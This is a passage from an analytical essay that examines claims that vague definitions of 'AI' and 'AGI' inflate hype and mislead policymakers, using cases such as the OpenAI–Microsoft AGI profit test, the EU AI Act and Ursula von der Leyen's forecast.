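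Each of these efforts meets Monett's demand that people say what they mean, but together they illustrate her complaint, because a reader who hears that AGI has arrived, or that it is a little over half finished, learns little without knowing whose definition is in use. Choosing definitions more carefully may not fix this. Wang judges definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Joseph Chen, who is not one of the *Nature* group, also starts from Carnap's criteria but arrives at a different definition. Wang partly expects such differences, since the criteria conflict and researchers weight them differently.

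### Can one deny an undefined property?

The lack of a definition is also a problem for the statement in Monett and Grigorescu's 2024 footnote that algorithms are not intelligent. In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, luccogzest, a blogger who has researched motivation and autonomous agents, raises the problem for both sides. The blogger describes arguments in which one person points to the difficult problems AI systems solve and another replies that the systems merely predict the next piece of text. When someone says that AI isn't really intelligent, luccogzest first asks how they define the word.

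The best reply is that whoever applies the word should define it. If a shop sells a tonic that "restores vitality", a customer can doubt the claim without having a theory of vitality. The shop has to say what the tonic does and provide evidence. Bender partly supports this view by saying that discussions of AI without working definitions "risk incoherence", although her warning also applies to people who deny that machines are intelligent.

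This reply justifies a weaker claim than the one in the footnote. The customer can say that the shop has not shown that the tonic restores vitality, but to say that it does not restore vitality, the customer needs to know what would count as restoring it. Likewise, the burden of proof supports only the claim that nobody has shown that these algorithms are intelligent, not the claim that they are not intelligent.

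Under some serious definitions, even simple algorithms have a degree of intelligence, so Monett and Grigorescu can't defend the stronger sentence by arguing that algorithms fail whichever definition people choose. The panel whose text AI100 reproduces puts calculators and thermostats on the same spectrum of intelligence as human brains, and says that a calculator differs from a brain in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. Legg and Hutter give even an agent that acts at random a low but nonzero score, since some environments reward any action.

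Monett and Grigorescu could instead adopt a definition under which the denial is true. Under Wang's definition, the mathematical model is not intelligent, and neither is any other system whose ability stays constant. But Wang proposed his definition to build an intelligent machine, and he says such a machine would still run on algorithms at the lowest level. If Monett and Grigorescu adopted it, they would have to give up their view that the idea of machine intelligence is itself wishful.

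The safer course is for Monett to decline to call a system intelligent until its maker defines the word, and then to examine the evidence that the system meets that definition. She would have to give up the flat denial in the footnote, but she would not need her own definition, and the maker would still have to support its claim.

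## How vague words feed inflated claims and confuse policy

Monett and Grigorescu argue that people in the industry tend to adjust the meaning of "AI" to fit whatever they are selling. If so, sellers benefit from leaving the term undefined. That would explain how vague words lead to inflated claims, which is step 3 of the argument.

### How the words stretch

The easiest way to stretch "AI" is to put the label on more products. Monett and Grigorescu mention companies that advertise programs as having AI when the programs have none. This accusation is awkward for anyone who also holds that nobody agrees on what AI is. A firm whose product follows a few dozen fixed rules can reply that researchers have long counted such programs as AI, including expert systems like the one Monett worked on in Havana. But this easy defence supports step 3, because a customer can't show that the advertisement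 is false without a definition the firm accepts.

Bender thinks that grouping unrelated technologies under one name is part of the marketing. If a single thing called AI can predict how proteins fold, play chess and translate, it seems able to learn almost anything, and success in one area raises expectations in the others. Bender objects that these are separate systems built for different purposes. That is still true of programs that predict protein folding or match faces, but much less true of the large language models of 2026, since a single one can translate, write software and do mathematics.

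Monett and Grigorescu also object to verbs such as "understanding", "reasoning", "comprehending" and "thinking", which they list among the unscientific claims that they say are becoming the norm. They take the phrase "conceptual borrowing" from Floridi and Nobre, who write about how AI and brain science use each other's vocabulary. They also cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". The name made it look as if the program already did what its author hoped it would do. McDermott suggested calling that part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that it understood something.

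Suppose a gas company says its chatbot understands customers' complaints. The engineers may mean that it sends 95% of complaints to the right department. But customers take the word to mean what it would mean for a clerk, and a clerk who understood a complaint about a bill would also notice if it mentioned a smell of gas in the kitchen. Customers therefore rely on the chatbot for more than the engineers have evidence it can do.

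Borrowed words don't always mislead, though. Nobody expects a laptop's "memory" to work like a person's, because people have used computers for decades and manufacturers state memory in gigabytes. "Understanding" is more likely to mislead because it has no familiar unit and chatbots reply in ordinary sentences. The list in the 2024 paper also puts "reasoning" beside "being sentient", which are very different claims. Researchers can check whether a program's conclusions follow from its premises, but they have no comparable test for whether it feels anything.

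Monett and Grigorescu blame some of the exaggeration on ignorance. Drawing on a 1986 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, they describe software as having several levels, from the circuits up to the languages in which programmers represent a problem. They suggest that most people who hype AI may not understand the basics of at least one level. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because some of the boldest claims come from the heads of companies that build the systems. Financial interest, which the 2024 paper also stresses, explains those claims better.

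Guest, Suarez and sixteen colleagues, including Monett, go further in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2026). They write that expressions such as "generative AI" are "by design" used to "dazzle and sidestep scrutiny", and they compare universities' acceptance of AI companies' rhetoric with their earlier acceptance of the tobacco and oil industries' reasoning. This is a claim about intention, which is harder to establish than a claim about effects. Internal tobacco company documents eventually showed what executives knew and planned, and proving a similar design behind "generative AI" would take similar evidence.

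The 2024 paper analyzes other people's work and does not measure how much vague words add to exaggeration. Monett and Grigorescu list ten conditions behind the AI boom, including faster chips, vast amounts of data, investment, badly paid workers who label the data, and marketing, but they do not list vague definitions. They call the list incomplete, and it concerns the boom rather than the hype, but it suggests that much of the excitement would have arisen even with an agreed definition.

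### "AGI" as a test case

AGI is a good test of step 3, because companies have made large promises about it and its meaning has been worth a lot of money. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the investment company SoftBank, spoke at Donald Trump's press conference announcing Stargate, a project to build AI data centres. Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow and solve problems that people had never thought they could solve. He gave neither a date nor a test, so his claim would be hard to disprove. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, opens by quoting Son and calls AGI "a vague signifier".

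OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms. Under its earlier agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover the technology from then on. OpenAI therefore had a reason to prefer a definition that was easy to meet, while Microsoft had a reason to prefer a demanding one. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. The technology writer M.G. Siegler describes the definition of AGI as central to the battle over OpenAI's future. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms, which required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI and extended Microsoft's rights to later models until 2032.

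The profit test supports Monett and Grigorescu's charge that companies fit words to their interests, because profit is a poor measure of how broad a system's abilities are. A company could pass the test with one hugely popular product, while a laboratory that gave away a system able to do any job would fail it. But the test is more exact than most academic definitions of AGI. If OpenAI had passed it and announced AGI, few readers would have guessed that the announcement was about earnings. An exact definition would therefore not solve Monett's problem unless the public also knew which definition the company was using.

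Siegler notes that people in the industry have been shifting from the term "AGI" to "superintelligence", which some use for a higher level of ability and many others use for the same thing. A company that has promised AGI can therefore start promising superintelligence, and investors may not be able to tell whether it has raised its goal or only renamed it.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains that the differences between definitions of AGI have become more important because AI's abilities are "jagged", very strong at some tasks and weak at others. AI may therefore meet some definitions long before others. If it had improved evenly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, it might have met them all at about the same time. Toner notes that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it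 was a decade or more away. Further declarations followed in September 2026, about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Someone who says that AGI has arrived may be right under a reasonable definition, so these declarations are not necessarily hype. The vagueness also helps sceptics, because someone who says that AGI is ten years away can raise the standard each time a system meets it. In both cases, the vagueness protects the speaker from being proved wrong. This supports the more modest version of step 3, in which vague words make exaggeration harder to expose.

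Researchers can also mislead each other with the term "AGI". Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that talk of AGI worsens six obstacles to choosing good research goals. They call one the "Illusion of Consensus", in which people who use the same term appear to share a goal when they don't.

Monett has said much less about AGI than these critics have, and direct statements from her on AGI or the risk of human extinction are hard to find. Neither term appears in the 2024 paper or in the slides for *The Algorithmification of Society*, the 2025 lecture at the University of Tartu in which she restated the paper's argument. She comes closest in the abstract for her Copenhagen lecture, published by the University of Copenhagen, where she criticises "anthropomorphic and dystopian views" for placing machines at or above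 the human level and crediting them with intelligent capabilities that they do not have. This suggests that she regards some warnings about AI as another form of exaggeration, but it doesn't amount to a position on extinction. Her criticism also wouldn't answer everyone who gives such warnings, because a person can fear that a program could shut down a country's hospitals without calling the program intelligent.

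### Definitions in laws and in speeches

Lawmakers can't leave AI undefined, because courts need to know which systems a law covers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The system may, but need not, adapt after people start using it, so the Act can cover a model that never changes and that Wang would not call intelligent. The definition does not mention human thought. Monett and Grigorescu quote it and concede that it might be general enough for regulatory purposes.

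This concession is significant because it means legislators can regulate AI before researchers agree on what intelligence is. The Act's definition is a working definition, like the railway's age limit for child tickets. People can still argue about what it covers, for example whether a spreadsheet that extends a sales trend into next year "infers" anything, but a court can settle that for legal purposes without a theory of intelligence.

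Earlier policy documents were often less careful. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and reviewed policy documents. The researchers favoured definitions based on systems' technical functions, while policymakers used definitions that compare machines with human thinking and behaviour. Krafft and colleagues warned that the human comparison suits hypothetical future machines better than systems already in use, so regulators might overlook existing harms. This warning is less apt in 2026, when AI can do far more, but a definition based on human thought could still exclude a simple program that wrongly refuses someone a loan.

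Krafft and colleagues' findings support step 4's claim about confusion, because two groups that needed to talk to each other meant different things by "AI". The findings don't show that marketing caused the difference. Alan Turing compared machines with people in 1950, long before the AI industry existed, and policymakers could have learned to make that comparison from researchers.

A speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, is better evidence of companies' influence. In May 2025, as The National (2025) reported, she told a budget conference that people had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and "now we expect this to happen already next year". In November more than 70 scientists asked her to retract the statement, according to RTÉ. Their letter, which appears in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), refers to a Commission disclosure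 showing that she had relied on Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic, the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI. The signatories called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". Monett seems to have signed the letter, since a forum commenter called Lapra listed her among names apparently taken from it.

The disclosure is valuable because it traces a politician's belief to particular people with something to sell, which studies of public opinion can rarely do. It doesn't show that von der Leyen repeated the forecast because it was vague. "Human reasoning" is a vague term, and it let her repeat the forecast without saying what would count as fulfilling it. But if the three executives had predicted a particular score on a particular test, she might well have repeated that too, because she trusted them.

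It is also unclear how much the belief changed policy. Kris Shrishak, who signed the letter, and Abeba Birhane think it changed policy a good deal. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) describe the Commission as leaning on the views of American technology executives. The letter had more than 200 signatories by the time they wrote. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a similar charge about the United States, where it says the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in debates about AI's effects on society. This could happen if, for example, a town council objected to a data centre's water use but everyone believed that the machines inside would soon cure cancer, which would weaken the council's case. To confirm that the promise has affected policy, someone would have to find decisions that would have gone differently without it.

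### Whether literacy is the right remedy

Monett and Grigorescu's main remedy is critical AI literacy, which they want in national curricula from school to professional training. This includes knowing how AI works, but they think people also need to ask who profits from a system, whose data it uses, which rights it erodes, and whether anyone should use or build it at all. They encourage people to try new tools and to accept that some don't deserve the attention they get. They sum up their advice as "Verify, then trust!"

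Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argued in 2026 that this kind of remedy is mistaken, because hype matters for how it entrenches the AI industry's power, whether or not the claims are accurate. A company might, for example, truthfully advertise that its program reads X-rays better than most radiologists. Even if everyone involved understood the program perfectly, hospitals that bought it and stopped training radiologists could have to pay whatever the company charged a decade later. If Green is right, a campaign for better definitions and better-informed citizens could succeed completely and still leave the industry just as powerful.

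Monett and Grigorescu could reply that they are concerned with power too. Their paper calls for regulation and accountability, and they reject the idea that regulation must stifle innovation, since other industries innovate under strict rules. They could add that accuracy still affects power. A hospital that asks for evidence will at least turn down programs that don't work, and a Commission president who had done the same might not have repeated the executives' forecast.

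Their reply has some merit, but Monett herself gives a reason to doubt the value of literacy. In the Copenhagen abstract, she criticises institutions for leaving the ethics of AI to individual users, and adds that "being aware of the harms alone does not reduce them". A school that taught pupils to question tools but kept buying them would similarly leave the responsibility with individuals. Literacy will probably help most among people who can refuse a product on behalf of many others, such as those who buy software for a hospital or draft a regulation. Green's objection is hard to answer in the case of people without that power.

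### A failed forecast

Monett and Grigorescu also wrote in the 2024 paper that the AI field was "slowly imploding", with trust eroded and the debate politicised, and that the next AI "winter" might come soon. They use "winter" to mean a period of great disappointment and major funding cuts, like the one that followed a critical British report by James Lighthill in 1973.

In July 2025, less than a year after the paper appeared, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. That score is high enough for a gold medal.

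The forecast was wrong, because a field making progress of that kind is not imploding, and investors were paying for projects such as Stargate rather than withdrawing their money. Monett and Grigorescu did write only that a winter "might" come. If by "imploding" they meant a collapse of trust rather than of technical progress, they used a dramatic word with no stated test, which is what they object to when companies talk about AI. These successes don't affect their narrower remark about "local" winters in branches of AI that attract neither investors nor reporters.

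Von der Leyen's forecast also looks better than her critics allowed. By the time the scientists wrote to her in November 2025, AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, whose problems require long and original proofs. Whether this counts as approaching human reasoning in general depends on what she meant. The signatories can still say that she lacked good evidence in May 2025, since a poorly supported forecast can come true. But they were too quick to dismiss the executives' statements as marketing. People who build AI systems have an interest in praising them, but they also see the next models before anyone else, so their claims need checking even when the motive is obvious.

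The Olympiad results have less effect on what Monett and Grigorescu say about words, though progress in mathematics does weaken their objection to "reasoning". Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof, for example, writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If a company uses "reasoning" to mean producing long chains of inference that a computer can verify, its claim can be true and checkable. Proofs won't persuade someone who thinks reasoning also requires awareness, but a computer can check the mathematics without anyone deciding whether the program reasons. The gas company's customers have no such check, and they can't learn from an Olympiad score whether a chatbot will notice the smell of gas.
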